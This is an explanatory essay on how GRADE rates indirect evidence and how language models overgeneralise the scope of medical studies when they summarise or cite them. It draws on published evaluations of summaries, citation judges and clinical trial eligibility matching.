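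For interventions, a trial's directness can depend on who is asking. Researchers assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to be invited to a screening colonoscopy or not. The invitation lowered the relative risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. Many of those invited never had the test, and participation was as low as 33% in Poland. The trial is direct evidence for a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations, but a person deciding whether to have a colonoscopy wants to know what the test itself does. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that those who had the test had a 45% lower risk, or about 6 fewer cases per 1,000. That estimate fits the person's question better, but it has a higher risk of bias because people who attend screening may differ from those who don't.

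Sometimes a mismatch leaves the conclusion intact because reviewers know which way it shifts the result. In trials of two kidney cancer drugs, some patients whose cancer progressed on interferon-alfa switched to sunitinib or a related drug. This should have made the two groups' results more alike, yet the patients who started on one of those drugs still did better. Reviewers asking whether sunitinib is superior need not rate the evidence down, because the difference would only have been larger without switching.

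Problems with comparators arise mostly in trials of new drugs. Eight trials of newer antipsychotics gave the comparison group 20 milligrams of haloperidol a day, well above the recommended dose, which made the new drugs' advantage in side effects look larger than it was. A harder case is burosumab, a treatment for an inherited disorder in which the body loses phosphate. Reviewers wanted to compare it with the conventional treatment, phosphate salts and active vitamin D, but found only a trial against placebo. They reported burosumab's advantage over placebo as the largest it could have over conventional treatment, and rated the evidence down one level.

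Outcomes are the most common reason for concern. A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, such as bone density for fractures. Often a treatment improves the surrogate, but later trials find that patients are no better off. Outcomes are also the part of the PICO for which reviewers are most likely to rate down by two levels. In people with end-stage kidney disease, Guyatt and colleagues would rate down by two levels if a trial measured only calcium and phosphate instead of fractures and heart attacks. For bone density or calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, which may predict those events better, one level may be enough. It is hard to know how reliably a change in the surrogate leads to a change in the real outcome, and reviewers can't determine this from the trial they are rating.

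GRADE also uses "indirectness" for indirect comparisons, in which no trial has compared the two treatments of interest with each other. Suppose drug A has a relative risk of 0.60 against placebo and drug B has one of 0.80. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate for A against B:

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

The estimate includes the random error of both sets of trials, and it assumes that the two sets had a similar mix of effect modifiers. If A's trials enrolled patients who respond well to either drug, A could look better than B even if the drugs are equally good. *Core GRADE 5* leaves this problem to network meta-analysis, a method that combines trials of many treatments at once. For example, *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults* (2026) pooled seven trials that directly compared two sedatives, etomidate and ketamine. Its comparison of etomidate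 with a third sedative, propofol, depended entirely on trials that compared each of them with ketamine. A chatbot can create the same problem by accurately citing a placebo trial for each of two drugs and then declaring one drug better, although neither trial compared them.

### Groups that trials leave out

Many trials exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Others enrol too few migrants or refugees to report results for them separately. In *GRADE equity guidelines 3*, Welch, Akl and colleagues (2017) point out that disadvantaged people are more likely to have several illnesses, and so more likely to be excluded.

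They still recommend keeping the rating unless biological factors, social factors or local resources give compelling reasons to expect a different effect. They worry that lower certainty can weaken a recommendation and so reduce the use of an effective treatment in a group that may need it more than most. A Canadian panel followed this approach when it considered screening migrants for latent tuberculosis. None of the treatment studies had included migrants, but the panel saw no reason to expect a different relative effect and did not rate the evidence down. A panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did rate down the evidence on brief alcohol counselling for people with hepatitis C. Counselling had reduced drinking in 22 randomised trials, but the panel lowered the rating because none of them had included people with hepatitis C.

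These two decisions are hard to reconcile. The trials included neither group, and hepatitis C is not an obvious reason for counselling to work less well. Having the disease may even make people more willing to drink less.

Like simple extrapolation, the default of assuming no difference between groups is weakest when trials leave a group out altogether. Welch and colleagues describe ALLHAT, a large trial of blood-pressure drugs in which about 35% of participants were black, so researchers could look for a difference. Among black participants, strokes were 51% more common with an ACE inhibitor as the first drug than with a calcium channel blocker, and a US guideline panel changed its advice for black patients as a result. Had the trial enrolled only white patients, the default would have been to assume no difference. But Welch and colleagues also note that spurious subgroup effects are common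 and that few published subgroup findings meet the usual tests of credibility. The default therefore seems reasonable for people with a common second illness, many of whom resemble some of the participants. It is much weaker for pregnancy, where there are biological reasons to expect differences and where a trial without pregnant women cannot have measured harm to the fetus.

A treatment's absolute benefit may differ between populations even if its relative effect is the same. Welch and colleagues give the example of vitamin A supplements, which had a relative risk of 0.76 for death among young children. In a high-risk population with vitamin A deficiency, where 90 in 1,000 children would otherwise die, the supplements would prevent about 22 deaths per 1,000. In the low-risk population, where the estimated baseline risk was zero, they would prevent none. A model can explain this to someone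 from a group the trial excluded without casting doubt on the trial.

Reviewers sometimes make the opposite mistake and say there is "no evidence" for a group. Guyatt and colleagues describe panels that say this about children even though trials in adults exist. They consider even very low certainty evidence better than none, as long as reviewers label it honestly. By the same reasoning, "nobody has studied this in children, but in adults it works" is a better flag than "there is no evidence for children".

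### From certainty to wording

GRADE has standard phrases for each level of certainty. Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues (2026) list them in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of 102 systematic reviews. The definitions in the middle column paraphrase those in *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, another review that uses GRADE.

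| Certainty | What reviewers believe about the true effect | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | It is very likely close to the estimate | The treatment "reduces" the risk |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | It "probably reduces" the risk |
| Low | It may be substantially different | It "may reduce" the risk |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | The effects are "very uncertain" |

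A language model could use these phrases as they stand. Take people on dialysis who need a new heart valve and must choose between a mechanical valve, which requires long-term blood thinners, and one made of animal tissue, which doesn't. The studies comparing the valves gave only very low certainty evidence on bleeding. Reviewers therefore turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, in which it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. After rating down for the different population, they had moderate certainty. A flag could read:

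> A mechanical valve probably increases your risk of bleeding, because you would need long-term blood thinners. The evidence on bleeding comes from trials of warfarin in people who weren't on dialysis, so your surgeon can help you decide how much weight to give it when you compare the two valves.

The second sentence is needed because the verb shows only how much doubt there is, not where it comes from. "Probably" would be equally correct if the trials had enrolled the right patients but too few of them. Readers who don't know the convention may also mistake the formal rating "may reduce" for an everyday hedge.

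A certainty rating applies to the question that the reviewers asked. If a review of trials in adults concludes with high certainty that a drug "reduces" seizures, a model can't simply tell the parent of a four-year-old that the drug "reduces" seizures. It has to replace the review's target PICO with the parent's and judge again how well the trials fit. Often there is no rating to start from. In the overview by Pacheco and colleagues, the reviews had rated the evidence on efficacy for only 23 of 39 health conditions.

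### How far trained raters agree

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently rate the evidence in three systematic reviews. The raters agreed on directness in 41% of 51 assessments in the review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants. They agreed every time in the other two reviews, which covered shoulder surgery and pain relief after hip fractures.

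The perfect scores in two of the three reviews don't show that the raters could tell direct evidence from indirect. Agreement statistics such as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, can't be calculated if one rater gives every item the same rating, and this happened with directness in all three reviews. In the two with full agreement, both raters must therefore have given the same answer throughout.

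The raters also did not judge whether the studies' populations fit the question, because published guidance conflicted on whether applicability belonged in the rating. They assessed only surrogate outcomes and indirect comparisons. Even deciding which outcomes were surrogates took some judgement, since pain was a main outcome in the hip fracture review but only a step towards better function in the shoulder review.

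Later work has not removed the concern. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) sums up earlier studies of agreement and describes indirectness as the GRADE criterion that takes the most judgement. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) found moderate to substantial agreement between raters who applied GRADE to network meta-analyses. But GRADE ratings diverged from those of CINeMA, a rival system, as the networks grew and included more indirect evidence.

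Another team might have given a different rating, so critics can fairly question what a rating is worth. GRADE's defenders reply that the system makes judgements visible rather than eliminating them. Welch and colleagues want panels to report how they reached each judgement about directness, and GRADE's software has a checklist for this. Guyatt and colleagues add that panels rely on indirect evidence whether or not they admit it. They cite a study of recommendations labelled "expert opinion", most of which came from indirect evidence.

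This is a good argument for writing the reasons down, but a stated reason can still be wrong. The guidance sets no threshold for how likely an effect must be to differ before reviewers rate down the certainty of evidence. For surrogate outcomes, reviewers could use explicit assumptions to model the likely effect on patients, but Guyatt and colleagues left this out of Core GRADE because they expected little gain. In a chatbot's flags, the reason is probably more useful than the rating, because a reader can check whether the trials measured bone density instead of fractures but can't check a rating of "moderate certainty".

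### Language models as raters

Most research on automated rating concerns risk of bias, which depends on how well researchers ran a study, not on whether the study fits a question. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026) reports good agreement between GPT-5 and human reviewers on risk of bias (a kappa of 0.78), but this doesn't measure how well GPT-5 judges indirectness.

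EvidenceGRADEr, a classifier that Šuster and colleagues trained on 13,440 rated bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews, was an early attempt to cover the full set of GRADE criteria. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.3 to 0.4 for indirectness, inconsistency and publication bias. The researchers attribute the low scores largely to a shortage of training examples, because reviewers seldom rate evidence down for those three reasons.

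Modern language models do better on GRADE as a whole. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes ratings for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias, while ordinary code determines imprecision and limits the total reduction. They compared it with two general-purpose agents and another automated pipeline on 100 analyses from published reviews. Two researchers produced the reference ratings and agreed on 94.5% of them before discussing the rest.

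| System | Agreement on the five criteria | Agreement on total levels rated down |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 80.2% | 55% |
| Codex CLI | 62.2% | 45% |
| OpenHands CLI | 60.6% | 35% |
| meta-pipe | 57.8% | 31% |

MetaRigor's total was off by 0.41 levels on average, so most of its errors were small. Some of its advantage came from the code rather than the model. When Xie and colleagues had the model apply the rules instead, agreement on the criteria fell to 68.8%.

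The 80.2% pools all five criteria, so it doesn't measure how well the systems judged indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues note that serious indirectness is uncommon in systematic reviews because reviewers can choose trials that match their question. A system that always answered "no problem" could therefore agree with the reference on indirectness most of the time. The systems also worked from the comparisons, outcomes, risk-of-bias results and statistics for each analysis, which give little basis for judging whether a study's population fits the question.

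The developers of GRADE are cautious about handing these judgements to AI. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is building from explicit decision rules with human oversight, with generative AI features to come later. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) lists what a human must specify before a model rates the evidence, starting with the PICO question, and wants the model to justify all its key decisions. The intubation review mentioned above divided the work similarly, with a language model drafting the risk-of-bias assessments and people rating the certainty.

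A chatbot usually has no reviewer to write the PICO, so the model has to infer the target PICO or ask about it before it can judge the fit. The person asking may mention a drug and a symptom but not a pregnancy or kidney disease. The APPRAISE-RS system starts from the patient, applying GRADE criteria to a database of 348 randomised trials to recommend treatments for an individual. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) reports that clinicians were satisfied with the system's advice for 28 simulated patients, though satisfaction is a weak test of whether the ratings were right. Simulated patients also make evidence indirect. In *Large language models and artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of AI-written clinic letters, reviewers rated down the evidence partly because many studies used hypothetical cases.

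## Scope: claims that reach further than the study they cite

The scope of a claim is the set of people, conditions, places and times it covers. Scope inflation happens when a writer restates a result about the people studied as a result about everyone. For example, SPRINT's result was about Americans aged 50 or older with raised cardiovascular risk and no diabetes. A writer who links to the trial report to support "A target below 120 prevents cardiovascular events" extends that result to people in general.

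An inflated claim differs from fabrication, in which a model invents a study or a number, and from citation error, in which the source exists but doesn't contain the claimed result. Citing ACCORD for SPRINT's hazard ratio would be a citation error. A reader can catch either problem by checking that the source exists and contains the result. An inflated claim usually passes that check, because the study exists, the topic matches and the result is in the claimed direction.

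Overstating a study's scope also makes it harder for readers to notice that the evidence may not apply to them. A person with diabetes who reads "in adults without diabetes" can see that the trial left them out. If that phrase is dropped, they have no reason to wonder whether the trial included people like them.

### How summaries broaden a finding

In the largest test of this, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original texts. Most of the summaries came from a set of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 came from full medical articles. Two coders checked the result claims in every text for three kinds of broad statement.

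| Kind of broadening | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
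| From description to advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Communicators "should consider using more formal" designs (Claude 2) |

A text counted as broad if it contained at least one such statement. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were broad. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's 100 summaries were broad, as were 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close, with 40 broad summaries.

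One of the worst examples concerns the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The study's conclusion was that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in this group. It omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

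For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written for clinicians in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were much broader than the experts', with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, meaning the share of summaries that are broad divided by the share that are not. If 40% of the experts' summaries were broad, that ratio would put the models at about 76%, which is roughly twice the experts' share, not 4.85 times it. The figure also pools very different models. The study's regression coefficients imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API and about 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which stayed closest to the originals on abstracts, was not part of this comparison.

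Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

### Asking for accuracy made most models worse

Peters and Chin-Yee tried two alternatives to the plain request. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table below covers the medical abstracts. Each figure is the percentage of summaries that were broad minus the percentage of abstracts that were already broad, which was 20%.

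| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised the rate of overgeneralisation from 45% to 60% for ChatGPT-4o and from 26% to 67% for DeepSeek. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 11% to 4%. That difference of seven summaries out of 100 could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's rise is far too large to be. Across all the models and abstracts, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad summary.

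Nobody knows why the request for accuracy backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest it may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, though they acknowledge that this is untested. Another possibility is that a model avoids errors by leaving out details, such as doses, that it could get wrong. The experiment used only one wording, so it doesn't show that every request for accuracy backfires. Prompts that ask directly about the cited study's limits are a different remedy.

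Developers have since replaced all of these models. Peters and Chin-Yee thought the newer models in their sample were mostly worse than the older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. That trend is a poor basis for guessing about models released a year and a half later. In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the text. The same generalisations did not reliably appear, though he notes that one article is only an anecdote.

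### What readers take from a broad sentence

A change of grammar matters only if it changes who people think the result covers. A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret research conclusions. Each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The people and the models rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

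| Rating of generics, compared with laypeople | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 lower | 0.24 lower |
| Psychologists | 0.32 lower | 0.22 lower |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 higher | 1.05 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 higher | 0.69 higher |

The people with the most relevant training read the sentences most narrowly, and the models read them more broadly than the public did. The researchers then asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. It tended to justify this on the grounds that hedged wording is harder for non-expert readers to interpret. DeepSeek chose the generic only 4% of the time and, like most people, preferred "the study suggests". A model can therefore rate generics as very widely applicable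 without preferring to write them.

These results are a problem for the earlier study, which counted any move into the present tense as broadening, because tense doesn't seem to affect laypeople's judgments much. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), readers judged generic headlines no more generalisable than past-tense ones. Only the word "some" made a headline seem narrower, and only slightly. Peters and colleagues found that the past tense lowered ratings across their whole sample, but much more among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople. They now doubt that past-tense wording reliably stops the public from overgeneralising, although Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended it.

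Tense also had a large influence on the earlier scores. Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This is probably because a generic is in the present tense by definition, so a text can't gain its first generic without changing tense. In one of their examples, DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated with" less cancer where the abstract had "was associated with". The summary still named adults with obesity as the population and still compared surgery with no surgery, so few readers would be misled about who was studied.

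The odds ratio of 4.85 is therefore good evidence that those models wrote more generally than experts did, but weaker evidence that they obscured who was studied.

*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested that more directly. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each wrote plain-language summaries of 115 randomised trials, and two senior medical students rated how accurately each of the 345 summaries conveyed the four parts of PICO. A 4 meant an accurate description, and a 3 meant a vague or somewhat inaccurate one.

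| | Population | Intervention | Comparator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.12 | 3.52 | 3.20 | 3.56 |
| Alpaca | 3.30 | 3.70 | 3.42 | 3.77 |

Both models did worst on the population, followed by the comparator. The summaries described the participants less well than what was done and measured, which is a problem for anyone trying to judge whether a trial applies to them. The students also agreed less about populations than about the other three parts, so the gap may partly reflect how hard populations are to rate.

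Alpaca scored higher mainly because it copied much of the original text, and its summaries were no easier to read than the abstracts. GPT-4 lowered the reading level by almost three school grades but lost more of the detail. Simplifying a trial report usually means cutting qualifiers, which often define the population. In one case, the source described an experiment testing whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", which presented the study's aim as a result and left out that the subjects were rats.

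### Whether a checker notices the missing words

If models write inflated claims, a second model could in principle catch them, since developers already use language models to judge whether citations support claims. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a test of such judges. Each item pairs a cited passage with two claims. The passage supports the first claim as worded but not the second, which makes the same point more strongly along one of five axes.

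| Axis | Claim the passage supports | Strengthened claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking valproate in pregnancy "is associated with" a risk to the child's development | It "results in" that risk |
| Modality | Men may have been more susceptible to a 14th-century plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A drug was no better than another in children | It was no better in patients |
| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine now |
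| Number | Each Ebola case typically leads to about 1.5 to 2.0 others | Each case leads to 2.0 others |

The scope item in the table concerns convulsive status epilepticus, a seizure that does not stop by itself. The passage reports a trial comparing two drugs, levetiracetam and phenytoin, as second-line treatment in children. The supported claim is that the trial found levetiracetam not superior to phenytoin in children with the condition. The strengthened claim replaces "children" with "patients". The drugs, the condition and the result still match the passage, so a judge that looks for matching content will find plenty. To reject the strengthened claim, the judge has to notice that it no longer limits the result to children and that this limit matters.

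Under the generic prompt, the judge reads the passage with one claim at a time and decides whether the passage supports it. "Fully supported" scores 1, "partially supported" scores 0.5, and anything else scores 0. If the judge rates the claim about children as fully supported and the claim about patients as partially supported, the scores are 1 and 0.5, which is the right order. If it rates both as fully supported, they tie at 1.

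A tie counts as a violation, as does scoring the stronger claim higher. Wang and colleagues count ties because a tie doesn't help a system that uses the scores to rank, filter or repair sentences. If both claims score 1, the inflated one gets through. Rejecting both claims is also a violation. This may be safer, but it discards the sentence that the passage supports. Replies that the software couldn't read also counted as violations.

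Wang and colleagues gave 198 pairs to four judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. That makes 792 comparisons.

| Prompt | Violations |
|---|---|
| Does the passage support the claim? | 47.2% |
| Does the passage warrant the claim at this strength? (names the five axes) | 24.5% |
| The same question without the axes | 24.5% |
| A list of irrelevant criteria, such as fluency and citation placement | 50.9% |

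Asking the judges whether a claim went too far roughly halved the violations, and naming the axes did not reduce them further. With that question, the judges could often detect the problem without any hint about where to look.

A violation can be a tie or an unreadable reply, so the 47.2% is not the rate at which judges preferred the inflated claim. The prompt that names the axes allows only scores of 1 and 0, and the published averages imply that nearly all of its 194 violations must have been ties or unreadable replies. Ties may also explain why simply counting the words that a claim shares with the passage produced violations in only 32.8% of pairs, fewer than the judges produced under the generic prompt. Word counts give finely graded scores that seldom tie, and the average gap between the two claims' scores was tiny.

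Scope accounts for 40 of the 198 pairs. The annotators rated the mismatch as clear or worse in 39 of them, including 5 of the 11 most severe mismatches in the set. Under the generic prompt, the judges did best on relation, where a word like "causes" signals the mismatch. Wang and colleagues name modality, time and number as the harder axes and don't classify scope as easier or harder.

They chose passages with visible limits, so these rates don't measure how often real answers contain inflated claims. The judges also saw only one passage and one claim at a time. Someone checking an answer with thirty citations would have to repeat that comparison thirty times, and the passage shown might not contain the words that limit the result, as can happen with the SPRINT abstract.

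### Models from late 2026

The nearest test of current models concerns research papers more broadly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied them. The models searched for earlier papers and described how close each one came. Zyskind had another model run independently check what those papers covered and compared the results with the descriptions.

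One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol replied that researchers had substantially studied this, and it cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. That paper tested privacy decisions in other settings and used much more of each person's history. As in the example of the children and the seizure drugs, the result was stretched too far, but here the model extended it to a new setting and method instead of a new population.

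The six models made 43 claims that a paper answered the question or missed it by only one core part, and 34 of those claims were wrong. The core parts were the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design, similar to those in PICO. The 79% error rate looks worse than it is because Zyskind chose questions that nobody had answered, so few papers could have justified such a claim. A larger set of constructed questions is a better guide, and on it three of the models described as near matches between 18% and 24% of the papers that differed in several core parts.

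When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. Like the ForceBench judges, they did much better when asked specifically about the source's scope.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews. The models could search the web, but the researchers tried to block access to the reviews. Common failures included conclusions that were too broad because they didn't separate outcomes. For example, if a treatment relieves pain but doesn't improve movement, "the treatment works" overgeneralizes the outcome in PICO, but not the population.

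Jung and colleagues examined 20 logs in detail and found that 18 contained errors in how the model combined its evidence, such as presenting "very uncertain" findings with too much confidence. Six contained errors in finding or choosing sources, some of which led to overly broad conclusions. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached an F1 of 0.411, compared with 0.337 for the best system in the main experiment. The score covers every missing or unsupported fact, so we can't tell from it whether overly broad conclusions became less common.

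### When a broad statement is warranted

Grawitch mainly objects that Peters and Chin-Yee chose the wrong standard. An abstract is one of the most cautious and compressed parts of a paper. Authors routinely generalise further in the discussion section, where they explain what their results mean, and people read summaries partly to learn this. He argues that the experiment measured how closely models stick to a text and could not distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

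He is right that the experiment can't make that distinction. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that generic statements are sometimes warranted and useful, and that they did not assess whether the broader claims were true. They reply that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what is in the text, so a departure from it is a fault in the summary even if the broader claim is correct. They also compared full articles with the models' summaries of them. Full articles give authors much more room to generalise than abstracts do, and the summaries were still broader than the articles, with an odds ratio of 6.72.

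That reply works for summaries but less well for a chatbot answering a question, because a person who asks whether to take a statin doesn't want a faithful account of one trial. Peters and colleagues concede that the models' broad readings may sometimes be justified, since DeepSeek often cited related findings or scientific consensus to support its ratings. But they argue that even a well-replicated generic claim can hide variation between people, and that models may not correct for publication bias, which reviewers are trained to look for.

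The disagreement shrinks if we ask whether a claim is true separately from whether the citation supports it. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether a claim was true and judge only whether the passage supported it. Even if levetiracetam is also no better than phenytoin in adults, and a guideline panel might apply the children's trial to adults without rating it down, "a trial found this in patients" would still misreport a trial in children. "This was in children, and there is no particular reason to expect adults to differ" makes the same inference, and a doctor who knows of a reason can object.

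Later evidence can justify a broader claim, but only if the answer cites it. "A target below 120 reduces cardiovascular events" still overstates SPRINT's findings if the answer cites only that trial, even though BPROAD has since found a similar benefit in people with diabetes.

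## Fit to the asker: whether models notice that a source concerns someone else

An answer can describe a study's scope correctly and still mislead the person who asked. "In adults without diabetes, a target below 120 reduced cardiovascular events" fairly describes SPRINT. If the person asking has diabetes, a useful answer also has to point out that this group doesn't include them.

To flag that a trial excluded people with diabetes, a model has to know that the user has diabetes, compare that fact with the trial's entry criteria, and mention the difference in its answer. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same unflagged answer. The user may never have mentioned diabetes. The model may have read about it without connecting it to the exclusion, or made the connection in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. Each failure needs a different remedy, so a developer can't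 tell what to fix from the answer alone.

Many people who ask about a treatment would not have qualified for its trials, because trials often exclude people with other illnesses. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out that the treatment can differ too. In ordinary practice, a doctor may try several drugs in turn until one suits the patient, which a blinded trial doesn't allow. Even someone who would have qualified for the trial may therefore get a different treatment from the one tested.

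### When to ask first

A model can't check whether a source applies to the user if it lacks the relevant facts about them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measured how missing facts affect accuracy on three sets of clinical multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was between 58% and 69% with limited information about the patient, and between 86% and 91% with full information. More than half the answers were right even without the missing facts, partly because a model can guess among the options, so a chatbot that insisted on a full medical history would often waste the user's time.

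*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) proposes a system that asks for missing context more selectively. It uses a graph of medical knowledge to find the missing fact that would best separate the plausible answers, and asks the user for it. It repeats this until it has the context it needs or can find no further informative questions in the graph. A language model then writes the answer.

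A model should ask the user a question when the possible replies would lead to different advice, which is much like the test for a flag. In the earlier worked example, the treatment helped younger people by 4 percentage points and older people by 1. If an equally serious side effect occurred in 2.5 people in 100, only younger people would gain overall, so a model that doesn't know the user's age should ask. If it occurred in only 0.5 people in 100, both groups would gain, and the model could answer without asking.

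When only one or two facts matter, a conditional answer often works as well as a question: "If you have diabetes, this trial didn't include people like you." Conditional answers become unwieldy with more facts, since four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations. In an emergency, such as crushing chest pain, the model should tell the person to call an ambulance before asking about anything else.

Users seem willing to answer a model's questions. In interviews about people's own health concerns, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued a model that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

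Models often assume facts instead of asking for them. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) gave six models 171 questions from patients who needed help with a prescribed procedure. The instructions told the models not to assume anything they hadn't observed about the patient's state, and to offer criteria or ask for clarification instead. Depending on the model, an average of 36.3% to 59.1% of answers still contained an error. Some of these errors may have been about timing, such as moving on before the patient had finished a step, so the rates may overstate how often models invented facts. More context helped the models with the procedure but also led them to make new unsupported inferences about the patient.

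### Comparing a patient with a trial's entry criteria

Once a model has the facts, it should be able to make the comparison. The best evidence comes from clinical trial recruitment. Every trial has inclusion criteria, which participants must meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which rules a person out. Recruiters check patients' records against both lists, and researchers have spent years trying to automate this. Checking whether a trial's result covers a chatbot user requires the same comparison.

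Models do well when they check a patient against one criterion at a time. In *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of the field, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.93 on a standard set of 288 patients and 13 criteria, compared with 0.91 for the best earlier system. Another system, RECTIFIER, finds the relevant notes in a patient's record and has a model answer yes or no to each criterion. In one trial, it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a clinical licence.

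Judging whether a patient qualifies for a trial overall is harder than judging a single criterion. In six stroke trials, one model's F1 fell from 0.91 on single criteria to 0.81 on whole trials. If a model judges each of 13 criteria correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 13 right for only about 67% of patients. Flagging a mismatch is easier in one respect, because the model only has to find the failed criterion that matters. But false alarms add up in the same way, so a model that wrongly reports a mismatch on 3% of criteria would give about a third of fully eligible patients at least one false warning.

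Newer systems also face the problem of missing facts. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, in which a language model translates a clinical trial's criteria and a patient's record into formal conditions. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated rule, or unresolved. A logic solver, a program that checks whether conditions can all hold together, then decides whether the patient is eligible. Using GPT-5-mini, VERDICT agreed with the official judgement on 83.8% of 363 patient-trial pairs.

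The researchers traced all 59 disagreements to their causes. In 31 of them, VERDICT had read the criteria correctly but treated unreported information differently from the official judges. For example, if a record doesn't mention diabetes, a matcher must decide whether to assume the patient doesn't have it. Another 14 arose because the official judgements were looser than strict eligibility. VERDICT misread the text in only 10 cases, or 2.8% of all pairs.

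VERDICT also lists its assumptions and the conditions that would reverse its decision if they changed. A chatbot could flag both by saying that it assumed the user doesn't have diabetes and that its answer would change if they did. By contrast, *TrialJev* (2026), a matcher that scores eligibility in a single pass, gives no supporting evidence with its scores.

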